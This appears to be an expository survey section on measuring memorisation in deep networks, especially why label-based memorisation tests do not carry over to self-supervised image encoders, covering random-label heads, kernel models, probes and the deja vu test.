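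*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Becker, Konrad and colleagues, describes a way to measure memorisation during ordinary training and then to suppress it:

1. Give every training picture a second label, chosen at random and kept fixed. There are 100,000 possible labels for ImageNet and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.
2. Add an extra output layer, the random-label head, next to the layer that predicts the class. Both work from the same representation.
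3. Train the head to predict the random labels, but let this loss change only the head's own weights. The rest of the network then trains as usual.
4. Record how often the head is right. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so the head can succeed only if the representation contains details that identify individual pictures.
5. To suppress memorisation, add a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the head's probability for the correct random label. This penalty changes the rest of the network and leaves the head alone.

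The penalty is about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and 4.6 at p = 0.99. The head keeps learning to identify pictures while the rest of the network learns to make that harder.

Without the penalty, the head could predict about 70% of the random labels by the end of training a vision transformer on ImageNet. With it, training accuracy fell but test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, training accuracy did not change, and test accuracy fell even under a weak penalty. A small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 also got worse, so the type of network probably does not explain the difference. Becker and Risse had also reduced memorisation without improving generalisation in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024).

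Becker and colleagues think that whether memorising labels helps or harms accuracy depends on how thoroughly the training set samples each class. If a class has plenty of examples, a network that cannot memorise them has to use features they share, which are likely to hold for new pictures too. With too few examples, the shared features may be accidents of the sample, and new pictures are then more likely to resemble a memorised example than to have those features.

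On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty on memorisation helped only if the subset was a large part of the whole. If memorisation were always harmful, the penalty should have helped more on the small subsets, where the networks memorised more. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, networks trained with a strong penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while results for the larger classes were mixed. When networks were trained on ImageNet with some labels deliberately made wrong, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

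These results fit the long-tail theory well, but sampling may not fully explain the loss on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the penalty clearly reduced accuracy for classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, but CIFAR-100 has 500 per class. A class could still contain many groups with only one or two pictures, though Becker and colleagues did not count them. Near-duplicates also play a part, since the penalty did less damage on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicated test pictures in CIFAR-100 with new ones.

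The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet cannot be explained simply by less memorisation. The gain does depend on the network's ability to identify pictures, since reshuffling the random labels on every pass removed it. But the penalty acted on the last of 12 layers, and heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting random labels, so much of the memorisation had moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised all 12 layers, the heads failed at every layer, yet test accuracy did not improve. Penalising only layer 8 raised test accuracy about as much as penalising the last layer, even though later layers soon recovered the identifying details. Where a network keeps these details therefore seems to matter.

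It is also unclear how closely the penalty targets label memorisation, because the head's accuracy on individual pictures correlates at only 0.08 with the memorisation score. The head tests whether a picture can be identified from its representation, while the score measures whether the network needed that picture to get its class right. The head's accuracy also follows a bell curve, whereas the scores cluster near 0 and 1. Becker and colleagues regard the score as a measure of generalisation, so they see the low correlation as support for their view that reducing memorisation and improving generalisation are not directly linked.

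Across whole training runs, the head's accuracy and label memorisation can still rise and fall together. Dropout, weight decay and the penalty all lower both the head's accuracy and the share of planted wrong labels that the network fits. The head's accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a training procedure memorises, but not to which class labels it has memorised.

### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

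In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study whether a network can memorise arbitrary labels without losing any accuracy, which is a separate question from whether memorising them helps. They use a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A fixed rule labels most of the n training inputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. The remaining fraction, ε, are "facts", whose labels are chosen by coin toss. The training data does not show which inputs are facts, so they look exactly like label noise. Unlike with label noise, the model is scored on reproducing the facts it trained on as well as on following the rule on new inputs.

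A linear classifier cannot do both well. Weaker regularisation lets it fit more of the facts but pulls it away from the rule, and no setting makes both errors low. Farné and colleagues then analyse kernel regression, which predicts a label by comparing the input with every training input and adding up their weighted labels. The kernel is the function K that measures similarity. For very large n and d, only two properties of it matter:

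μ₁² = K′(0)  and  μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

Two different random inputs have almost no overlap, so the slope of K at zero, μ₁², controls how well the model learns the rule. An input overlaps completely with itself, which adds extra similarity, μ⋆². This lets the model store one input's label with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. If μ⋆ is above zero, the model can reproduce every fact when regularisation is close to zero.

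For the squared loss, one ratio gives the best of both:

μ₁/μ⋆ = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

At this ratio, a model with almost no regularisation reproduces all the facts and follows the rule as well as any kernel of this kind can with any amount of regularisation. The ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are facts and 0.44 when half are, so more facts require a larger μ⋆. Above the ratio, the model can follow the rule equally well only with regularisation that stops it from reproducing some of the facts. Below it, the model reproduces all the facts but follows the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common choice, a model can come close to reproducing all the facts while following the rule as well as possible, but never quite does both.

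Even the best kernel has a higher error on new inputs than the lowest possible with the same data. In one example with 10% facts, its error was 20.8%, while the lowest possible was 20.1%. Once the training set is large enough, quadrupling it halves the kernel's error but cuts the lowest possible error to a quarter, so the ratio between them doubles. It is an open question whether any network can improve at the faster rate and still reproduce the facts.

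Memorisation can at best be harmless in this model, because a coin-toss label contains no information about any new input, whereas it helps in Feldman's model because each memorised label also applies to the rest of its group. The two results are compatible. Feldman's argument requires a network to memorise useless labels too, but the kernel result suggests that this need not reduce its accuracy much on everything else.

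Farné and colleagues also tried the idea on CIFAR-10. The rule was to separate cats from dogs, and the facts were random cat-or-dog labels on pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures. They trained each network, froze its representation and refitted only the final layer with different amounts of regularisation. With an untrained two-layer network, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the cars wrong. Training the network improved accuracy on both the cars and the new cats and dogs. With a trained four-layer network, the best final layer for cats and dogs still reproduced the random label of every car. But cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can store their labels separately from the rule. The experiment did not include mislabelled cats or dogs, which would contradict the rule directly.

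## Which steps of these tests fail when there are no labels?

The memorisation score, tests that plant wrong labels and most proxy scores rely on comparing a network's predictions with labels. This step fails for an encoder trained without labels because it does not predict labels, and the obvious workarounds have further problems.

### A representation has no correct value

As with classifiers, a researcher can train one group of encoders with the blurred photograph of a bee and another without it, but cannot count how often each group predicts "bee". Each encoder outputs a list of numbers, often 768 or 2,048 of them, and no list is the correct output for that photograph.

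How far the list moves when training leaves the photograph out is not a reliable substitute, because lists from two different encoders are not directly comparable. Suppose an encoder represents each picture by just two numbers, and places the blurred bee at (1, 0) and a fly at (0.6, 0.8). Rotating everything by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), puts the bee at (0, 1) and the fly at (−0.8, 0.6). The bee has moved by √2 ≈ 1.41, but its distance from the fly is still 0.89. A linear probe would do equally well on either version, because its weights can be rotated too, so the move of 1.41 is not evidence of memorisation.

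Training does little to determine which rotated or reflected version of a representation comes out. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, point out that the losses used to train such representations usually depend only on distances or dot products, which stay the same when the whole space rotates or reflects. Where the loss applies to the output of a projection head, the head's first layer can undo any rotation of the encoder's output. Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *DuoJEPA* for LeJEPA, a recent method that pulls views of a picture together while keeping the outputs spread evenly in all directions. They add that the encoder's internal layers do not treat all directions alike, so training may still favour some orientations.

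A natural response is to undo the rotation before comparing. Put the two encoders' vectors for the same pictures into the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and look for the rotation or reflection Q that brings QX as close as possible to Y. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, applied this method to pairs of independently trained models that match pictures with text. Before the rotation, two models' vectors for the same pet photograph had a cosine similarity near 0, which for vectors of length 1 means a distance of about 1.41. A single rotation, fitted to many photographs at once, raised the similarity to between 0.8 and 0.9.

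A similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 still leaves a distance of 0.45 to 0.63, and the effect of leaving out one picture would have to be detectable on top of that. These models differed in their training data and sometimes in their architecture, so two runs of one procedure should agree better. But *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024) notes that there may be no rotation that lines up every vector on real data, even for encoders that differ only in their random seeds. The fit can also be much worse. Gokmen and colleagues trained encoders on paired data, such as optical and radar images of the same places, and found that a rotation related the two encoders closely when a term in the loss linked them, but much less closely when nothing linked them.

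Theory does not guarantee a small remainder either. Maystre and colleagues proved that

average squared distance after alignment ≤ √(2D) × δ

where D is the number of dimensions and δ is the typical difference between the two encoders' dot products for the same pair of pictures. With D = 768 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.39, which allows a typical distance of 0.63. The bound is a worst case, and real encoders may do much better. However, it covers only the average over all pictures, so a single unusual one could be much further off.

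Maps more flexible than a rotation bring the vectors closer together, but Gupta and colleagues found that these maps distort the relations between pictures and text. A map flexible enough to remove every difference between two encoders would also remove the difference used to measure memorisation.

Even a perfect alignment would not solve the main problem, which is telling whether a change in the encoder's output is an improvement. A classifier that goes from "fly" to "bee" on the blurred photograph has improved, because the correct label is "bee". But when an encoder's vector moves by 0.3, nothing in the vector shows whether the change was for the better.

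### No wrong labels to plant

Researchers can check a memorisation score by deliberately giving some training images wrong labels, such as "teapot" for a fly. These images are a positive control, a case where the right answer is known in advance, so a score that misses them is a poor one. This check is impossible when there are no labels. Even a fly that was mislabelled "bee" in the original dataset, and had a memorisation score near 1, is just an ordinary picture of a fly without its label.

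An unusual picture can't replace a planted label, because the researcher is trying to find out whether the encoder memorised it. In contrastive learning, a researcher could pair a crop of a fly with a crop of a teapot throughout training, so that the encoder could match them only by memorising the pairing. But this amounts to labelling the fly by hand, and it tests a kind of memorisation that ordinary training never requires.

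Masked autoencoding allows a better substitute. If a training picture consists of random noise, its visible patches contain no information about the hidden ones. A network that has not memorised the picture can do no better than predict the average pixel value, which gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the noise. Any lower error on that picture must come from memorisation. This method does not work for SimCLR, because two overlapping crops of one noise picture share pixels. A network could learn to match such crops even for noise pictures it never trained on.

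The control is also possible when the pictures have captions. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that the vector for a picture is close to the vector for its caption. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, trained such a model on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and gave wrong captions to 500 of the 5,000 pictures they were testing. Their score measures how much better a picture matches its caption in a model trained with the pair than in one trained without it. The wrongly captioned pairs averaged 0.586 and the correctly captioned ones 0.440.

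The score differs between the two groups in the expected direction, but it separates them less sharply than it does with class labels, where typical scores are near 1 for one group and near 0 for the other. This is probably because many captions would suit the same photograph. A model that has not trained on the pair cannot predict which caption the writer chose, so some of the match has to be memorised even when the caption is correct.

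### Making every picture its own class

Another idea is to create labels by giving each of the n training pictures its own class, numbered 1 to n. The network has to output "17" for any view of picture 17. This is a real training method, which Chen and colleagues trace back to work by Dosovitskiy and others in 2014, and it supplies a prediction that is either right or wrong. The memorisation score for picture i then follows in three steps:

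1. Let aᵢ be the probability that a network trained on all n pictures outputs i for picture i. This is the first term of the score.
2. Leave picture i out. No remaining picture has the label i, so the network either has no output for class i or has one that was never correct during training. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of such an output down on every picture. The second term is therefore 0, or very nearly.
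3. The score is aᵢ − 0 = aᵢ.

For any picture the network has fitted, aᵢ and the score are both 1, so the ordinary bee, the blurred bee and the fly all score 1. The average score over the training set therefore equals the training accuracy, whatever the network has learned. Feldman's theorem that the average score equals the train-test gap still holds, but only because test accuracy is always zero when every new picture belongs to a class that did not exist in training.

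Near-duplicates lower the ordinary memorisation score, but not the score computed when each picture has its own number as its label. If the training set contains two almost identical pictures of bees, a network trained without one of them would give it the other's number, which counts as wrong. Both pictures therefore keep a score of 1.

Testing the network on new crops of each training picture would make the first term vary. But the second term would still be zero, so the score would be the rate at which the network recognises those crops. That rate is probably highest for distinctive pictures and lowest for those with many lookalikes. Like the random-label head of Becker and colleagues, the score would measure only whether the network can identify a picture.

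The second term is zero because a class for picture i exists only if picture i is in the training set. SimCLR avoids this because a network can pick a view's partner out of a batch even for a picture it never trained on, but whether it picks correctly depends on the other candidates in the batch.

### Measuring the training loss on held-out pictures

Every self-supervised method has a loss, which researchers can compute for pictures outside the training set. Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?*, did this with SimCLR on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, training for up to 5,000 passes through the data. The loss on held-out pictures began to rise after about 500 passes and moved away from the training loss. They then split the loss into two terms:

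loss(i, j) = −s(i, j)/τ + log Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

The first term rewards similarity between two views of the same picture, and the second penalises similarity to the rest of the batch. On held-out pictures, the second term kept improving, while the first improved briefly and then got worse. The network was still getting better at bringing together views of its training pictures, but worse at doing so for new ones.

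This is good evidence, obtained without labels, that an encoder trained without them can overfit. But it is an aggregate result, much like the train-test gap of a classifier. Using the loss to score single pictures is harder, for two reasons.

SimCLR computes its loss on the output of the projection head. Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe on the encoder's own output was over 10 percentage points more accurate than one on the head's output. They also trained small networks to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a picture. The networks were right 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's output and 25.6% when given the head's, where guessing would give 25%. A score based on the loss could therefore miss details about a picture that the encoder keeps and the head removes.

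The other reason is the batch. Take a view whose partner has a similarity of 0.8, with τ = 0.5 and only one wrong candidate. If that candidate has a similarity of 0.2, the loss is

−log [ e^(0.8/0.5) / (e^(0.8/0.5) + e^(0.2/0.5)) ] = log(1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.26

If the wrong candidate has a similarity of 0.7, the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.60. The encoder and the two views are unchanged, but the loss has more than doubled because the batch happened to contain a different picture. The loss also depends on the number of candidates. With 100 wrong candidates at a similarity of 0.2, it is about 3.44.

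This also affects the proxy scores. Cumulative loss tracks label memorisation fairly well in classifiers, and a researcher could just as easily add up a contrastive loss over training. Over hundreds of passes, random differences between batches would mostly average out, and the total would depend on how many similar pictures the dataset contains. The model has to tell an ordinary bee apart from many other ordinary bees, while few other pictures resemble the blurred one. The ordinary bee could well end up with the higher total, whereas in a classifier the blurred bee would.

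Using the same candidates every time can remove the effect of the batch on the measurement. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues do this in their score for captioned pictures. They start with the similarity between a picture and its own caption, then subtract the average similarity to a fixed set of test pictures and captions that neither model trained on. But the batch still affects training. Each picture is also a wrong candidate for the others in its batch, so leaving out the blurred bee changes the training signal for every picture that would have shared a batch with it. Wang and colleagues mention this dependence between examples as a reason why differentially private training is hard to combine with many self-supervised methods.

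DINO has no wrong candidates, but leaving a picture out of training changes the teacher network, so both the target and the prediction change. The student can also match the teacher closely on the blurred bee even when both represent it badly. MAE's target is fixed, but its loss depends on both the encoder and the decoder.

### Generalisation becomes a question about many tasks

A classifier's average memorisation score equals its train-test gap, but an encoder has no test accuracy of its own. The loss on new pictures might serve as a substitute.

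Kakati (2026) tested this in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, using artificial pictures generated from three known numbers, two for shape and one for brightness. At regular points during training, Kakati froze the encoder and measured how well a simple linear formula could recover the three numbers from its output. In nine of ten runs with LeJEPA, recovery improved, then dropped sharply and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling. The version of the encoder with the lowest loss had a lower R² than the best version, by a median of 0.21 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

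Kakati generated new pictures for every pass through training, so the encoder never trained on the same picture twice. Because the training loss was always computed on new pictures, there was essentially no gap between training and test loss. A researcher who relied on that gap would have concluded that the encoder was generalising perfectly, even though it was losing information about what was in the pictures.

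The experiment used small encoders, one picture generator and a simplified version of LeJEPA. With a setting closer to the recommended one, only three of ten runs declined, and an MAE trained on the same pictures did not decline. The experiment does not establish how often this happens with photographs, but it does show that the loss cannot simply replace a test on a downstream task.

Once downstream tasks come in, the answer depends on which task and which test one picks. Chen and colleagues compared SimCLR with a supervised network of the same design on 12 sets of photographs. Four of them show the range:

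| Photographs | Linear probe, SimCLR | Linear probe, supervised | Fine-tuned, SimCLR | Fine-tuned, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 76.9% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| Cars | 60.0% | 68.8% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Flowers | 95.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Pets | 89.2% | 92.3% | 92.1% | 93.2% |

On cars, SimCLR is far behind with a linear probe and slightly ahead after fine-tuning. On flowers the order changes the other way.

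Whether memorisation helps generalisation therefore becomes a separate question for each downstream task. Removing the blurred bee from an encoder's training data might make a probe worse at recognising insects without affecting its accuracy on cars. Wang and colleagues deal with this by testing their encoders on several classification datasets, segmentation and depth estimation. Each of these tests needs its own labels or measurements, even though training the encoder required no labels.

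### Thousands of long training runs

Feldman and Zhang's sampling method needs 2,000 to 4,000 trained networks, and self-supervised training takes longer than supervised training. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which took about 1.5 hours for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their best results required 1,000 passes, or about 15 hours. Training each network on a subset containing 70% of the pictures would take about 10.5 hours, so 2,000 networks would occupy all 128 cores for about 2.4 years.

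The figure is far higher for a recent encoder. Siméoni and colleagues put the training of their largest DINOv3 model at 61,440 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Two thousand such runs would take about 123 million processor-hours, roughly 14 times their estimate for the entire DINOv3 project, including experiments.

Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the computation needed to test classifiers by training most of the network only once. They trained a network on the whole dataset, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on each random subset. The resulting scores failed completely at finding memorised examples. The frozen layers had already trained on every picture, so the method no longer compared networks trained with a picture to networks trained without it. This shortcut is even less promising for encoders, because the frozen layers are the part that researchers want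 to test.

These tests need a lot of compute with or without labels, since training a supervised network of the same size for as long would take about as much. This limits researchers to studying small encoders on small datasets, or to leaving out thousands of pictures at once and training only a few encoders. Scores from small encoders may not hold for one the size of DINOv3.

### Is the missing label really the obstacle?

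The memorisation score carries over with hardly any change to language models, which train on plain text that nobody has to label. The lack of human labels is therefore not the root of these problems.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a score for a document x:

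mem(x) = average M(model, x) over models trained with x − average M(model, x) over models trained without x

M can be any measure of how well a model does on x. They used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. If models trained with a recipe predict 60% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 35%, the recipe scores 0.25.

They took about two million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia articles. For each collection they trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, for 60 passes. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. The rankings were stable with far fewer than 400 models, since two separate groups of 96 ranked the documents in nearly the same order.

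The results resemble those for classifiers in several ways. Tables, passages in foreign languages and text in capital letters had the highest scores. One old press release written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Documents made from a common template, such as automated reports on share options, scored about 0.04, because models trained without one of them had learned the template from the others. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). Some of the hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly.

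The scores are distributed differently, though. Most pictures in a labelled dataset score close to 0 or close to 1, while about 85% of the news articles never scored above 0.2 during training, and only 0.5% stayed below 0.1. A network either predicts a picture's single label or does not, whereas a document has hundreds of tokens, many of which a model can predict from grammar and general knowledge without having trained on that document.

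Unlabelled pictures can have a memorisation score as well, if the model outputs a probability for the picture itself. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, studied variational autoencoders, which learn how likely different pictures are and can generate new ones. Their score is

mem(x) = log P(x, trained with x) − log P(x, trained without x)

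A score of 10 means that the picture is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under models that trained on it as under models that did not. To save computation, van den Burg and Williams divided the data into equal parts, trained on all but one part at a time, and repeated this with new divisions. On CIFAR-10 the scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Unlike classifier scores, these scores have no fixed scale, and van den Burg and Williams warn against comparing them between datasets.

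Models that predict the next token or the pixels of an image don't need human labels, because the data contains the right answers. These answers are the same for every model, regardless of its random seed or the other examples in the batch. Rotation of the internal vectors isn't a problem either, because two language models that arrange these vectors quite differently can still be compared by the probabilities they assign to each token in the same vocabulary.

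Labels in training are not enough by themselves. Suppose someone removes the last layer of a supervised classifier and uses the layer below it as an encoder, which is common practice. The network trained on labels, but the vectors that now form its output have no correct values, and two such networks may again differ by a rotation. A language model whose internal vectors serve as representations of documents has the same problem. Whether the score applies depends on which output a researcher examines:

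| Output under study | Human labels in training? | Correct answer for that output | Can the score be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's predicted class | Yes | The label | Yes |
| Classifier's second-to-last layer | Yes | None | No |
| Language model's next token | No | The next token in the text | Yes |
| Autoencoder's probability for a picture | No | The picture itself | Yes |
| MAE decoder's pixels | No | The hidden pixels | Yes, for encoder and decoder together |
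| Encoder's representation | No | None | No |

Encoders therefore lack a fixed target for the output that people go on to use. MAE has a fixed target, but for the decoder's output. A variational autoencoder also contains an encoder, but the score applies to the probability that the whole model assigns to a picture, not to the encoder's vectors.

Comparing models trained with an example to models trained without it does not depend on labels. The definition used by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues leaves the measure M open, so it would work for encoders given a suitable M. That measure must mean the same thing in every encoder, and it must be clear whether a higher value is better or worse. Distances between two outputs of the same encoder meet the first requirement because rotating the outputs does not change them. Wang and colleagues build their score from the distances between views of one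 picture. The alternative is to train a classifier on top of the encoder, but this requires labels again.

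## Can labels be added back after training to test an encoder?

A linear probe turns an encoder's output into class predictions, so one could freeze the encoder, train a probe on top of it with labels, and run the usual label tests on the two together. The results are well defined, but they mostly measure memorisation by the probe. Labels are more useful when a test uses them only to read out what the encoder already holds, as the déjà vu test does.

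### How much a probe memorises

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, ran the random-label test on encoders. They trained the encoders on CIFAR-10 without labels, froze them, gave every training picture a random label and trained a linear probe to predict it. The probe fitted 22% of the random labels on a SimCLR encoder and 18% on an encoder trained with AMDIM, another contrastive method. Guessing would give 10%, while the small Inception that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch fitted 100%. With true labels, however, the SimCLR probe reached 94% accuracy on the training set and 92% on the test set.

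The low scores are unsurprising because a linear probe with 2,048 inputs and ten classes has only 20,480 weights to fit 50,000 unrelated labels.

Bansal and colleagues also studied a milder kind of noise, in which they replaced each label with a random one with probability η, usually 5%. They measured four accuracies, always against the original labels:

- Train is the accuracy on the training set after training on clean labels.
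- Test is the accuracy of that same classifier on new pictures.
- Train(η) is the accuracy on the whole training set after training on the noisy labels.
- NTrain(η) is the accuracy of the noisily trained classifier on only those training pictures whose labels changed.

The train-test gap then splits into three parts:

Train − Test ≤ [Train − Train(η)]₊ + [NTrain(η) − Test]₊ + [Train(η) − NTrain(η)]₊

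The sign ₊ means that a negative difference counts as zero. Without it, the three differences add up to exactly Train − Test, so the inequality holds for any training procedure.

The first part, the robustness gap, is the accuracy lost on the training set because of the noise. The second, the rationality gap, is positive if the classifier does better on pictures it trained on with a wrong label than on pictures it never trained on. That would be odd, since a wrong label should be worse than none. The third, the memorisation gap, is large if the classifier reproduces the wrong labels and so misclassifies those pictures in particular.

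A network that fits every noisy label has a memorisation gap close to 100 points. With ten classes and η = 5%, about 4.5% of the labels really change, because a random label is sometimes the original one. The network scores 95.5% on the whole training set and 0% on the changed pictures, so the gap is 95.5 points. For probes it is usually much smaller:

| Data and encoder | Train-test gap | Robustness gap | Rationality gap | Memorisation gap | Test accuracy |
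|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR (ResNet-50) | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 92.00% |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM (its own architecture) | 6.68 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 5.69 | 87.38% |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM (ResNet-50) | 14.73 | 1.81 | 0.00 | 16.63 | 66.28% |
| ImageNet, SimCLR (ResNet-50) | 11.07 | 1.22 | 2.13 | 7.73 | 68.73% |
| ImageNet, SimCLRv2 (ResNet-101) | 11.02 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 7.51 | 76.72% |
| The same SimCLRv2 encoder, probe trained on altered copies | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 77.24% |

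The gaps are in percentage points. In most rows, the memorisation gap is the largest of the three parts of the difference between training and test accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues proved that this gap has to be small when the probe is simple:

memorisation gap ≤ (1/η) × √(C / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and C measures the complexity of the probe alone, so the size of the encoder does not affect the bound. The simplest choice for C is the number of bits needed to write down the probe, but on CIFAR-10 this makes the bound too large to be useful. Even at one bit per weight, 20,480 weights give a bound of about 900 percentage points. The experiments used a smaller measure, which is how much the probe's errors reveal about the changes to the labels, estimated by repeating the noisy training 20 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on ImageNet. This reduced the bound to about 16 points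 for the SimCLR probe in the first row, and to 47 or 48 points for two SimCLRv2 probes on ImageNet. These bounds are loose, but most bounds for networks trained from scratch with labels are too large to guarantee anything.

### Why a small gap does not clear the encoder

The encoder never receives labels that are added after training. Suppose a researcher relabels a photograph of a fly as "teapot" before training the probe. The encoder gives the photograph the same representation whatever its label, so only the probe can memorise "teapot". If the probe fails to, it may have too few weights, and the encoder may still have stored the photograph in detail.

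Bansal and colleagues illustrate this point with an extreme case, in which a good encoder is changed to give its usual output for every training picture and a list of zeros for any other picture. A large enough network could do this, but it would have to store the training set to recognise those pictures. A probe trained on the changed encoder receives the same inputs as before. For the SimCLR encoder in the first row, training accuracy would stay at about 94% and the memorisation gap at 0.78 points, but test accuracy would fall to 10%. The rationality gap would rise from 0.97 to about 83 points.

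The rationality gap detects this encoder's memorisation only because the memorisation also ruins its output for new pictures. Another encoder could store details of its training pictures and still represent new ones properly, and then none of the three gaps would need to be large.

The last two rows of the table are evidence of the same thing from a real encoder. Both rows use the same SimCLRv2 encoder, but in the last row the probe was trained on ten altered copies of each picture. The memorisation gap fell from 7.51 points to 0.80, even though whatever the encoder had stored about those pictures had not changed.

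A probe that fits wrong labels easily is not good evidence that the encoder has memorised its training pictures. With only 2,000 pictures and a representation of 2,048 numbers for each, a linear probe can fit any labels, provided that no picture's representation is a weighted sum of the others. An encoder with random, untrained weights would normally meet this condition. The size of the read-out matters too. The random-label heads used by Becker and colleagues, which had thousands of possible labels, could predict many of those labels from a supervised network's representation.

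### Leaving pictures out of the probe's training

One could instead compute memorisation scores for the probe, by training thousands of probes on random subsets while the encoder stays fixed. This is the shortcut that failed when Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a supervised network. On CIFAR-100 it was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but almost all of the memorisation disappeared from the scores:

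| Part retrained on each subset | Pictures scoring above 0.25 | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 18,099 | 72.3% |
| Last layer only | 38 | 75.8% |

The last layer probably had nothing left to memorise. Lack of capacity is a less likely explanation, because the layer has more than 200,000 weights for 50,000 pictures. When the full network trained on the blurred bee, its earlier layers learned to place that picture near the other bees. A new last layer trained without that picture classifies it correctly from its position, so the picture's memorisation score is near 0. The test accuracies fit this explanation. The new last layers trained on only 70% of the labels but did as well as the original network, which trained on all of them and scored 75.9%.

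Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the representation. With their shortcut, they also found 457 pairs in which a training picture strongly influenced the result on a test picture, but they could see no resemblance between the pictures in most of these pairs. A low-compute score of this kind can therefore miss memorised pictures and link training pictures to the wrong test pictures.

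An encoder trained without labels cannot have used the label "bee" to move the blurred bee towards the other bees, so a probe may have more left to memorise than the last layer of a supervised network does. But the score would still measure whether the probe needed that label, not what the encoder had stored.

Testing whether an encoder has memorised a picture requires comparing two encoders, one trained with the picture and one trained without it. The probe should not train on the picture in either case, because the probe itself could memorise the label. Even then, if the picture shows a bee, both encoders may represent the bee well enough for a probe to label it correctly, so a test that hides the bee is more revealing.

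### The déjà vu test

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested whether an encoder can connect the background of a training picture with an object that the background does not show. The test has six steps:

1. Split the ImageNet training set into three parts that share no tested pictures: A, B and a public set of 500,000 labelled pictures.
2. Train one encoder on A, called the target model, and a second one in the same way on B, which serves as the reference model. Neither uses labels.
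3. Take a picture from A and cut out the largest piece of background that does not overlap the object. ImageNet provides boxes around the objects in some of its pictures, which makes this possible.
4. Run the piece of background and the whole public set through the target model, and find the 100 public pictures whose representations are closest to that of the background.
5. Predict the most common label among those 100 pictures.
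6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the reference model, which did not train on the picture.

If both models predict the object correctly, it can probably be inferred from the background, as a basketball can be from a basketball court. If only the target model does, it has probably memorised the connection between the background and the object.

This design avoids the main problems with comparing representations. The test measures distances only within one encoder, so it does not matter if the two encoders differ by a rotation. It then compares the encoders by predicted class, which has a correct answer. Neither encoder is trained with the labels.

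In one example, the background of a picture of a dam shows only water. For the reference model, the nearest public pictures include sea turtles and submarines, which also appear in water, while all the nearest pictures displayed for the target model show dams. Memorised details can be finer than a class label. ImageNet has one class for badgers, but backgrounds from pictures of European badgers led to pictures of European badgers, and backgrounds from pictures of American badgers led to pictures of American badgers. Meehan and colleagues picked the badger pictures by hand from the strongest cases, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

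### How much the test finds

Most of the measurements are for VICReg, a method that gives views of the same picture similar representations while keeping the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated. A prediction counts as confident when most of the 100 neighbours have the same label. For the most confident 1% of training pictures, predictions from the VICReg target model identified the object correctly nearly 95% of the time. The reference model was much less accurate, though still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, because the background often helps identify the object.

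To get a single number, Meehan and colleagues take the most confident 20% of predictions from each model and subtract the reference model's accuracy from the target model's. They call the difference the déjà vu score. They also count how many pictures fall into each of four groups, here after 1,000 passes through the data:

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target model right | Correlated | Memorised (over 15%) |
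| Target model wrong | Misrepresented (under 5%) | Unassociated |

If the target model had memorised nothing, about as many pictures should fall in the "memorised" group as in the "misrepresented" group by chance. Subtracting the misrepresented share from the memorised share gives the paper's estimate that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set in this sense. This difference is also the gap in accuracy between the two models over all the tested pictures, much as the average memorisation score gives a classifier's train-test gap.

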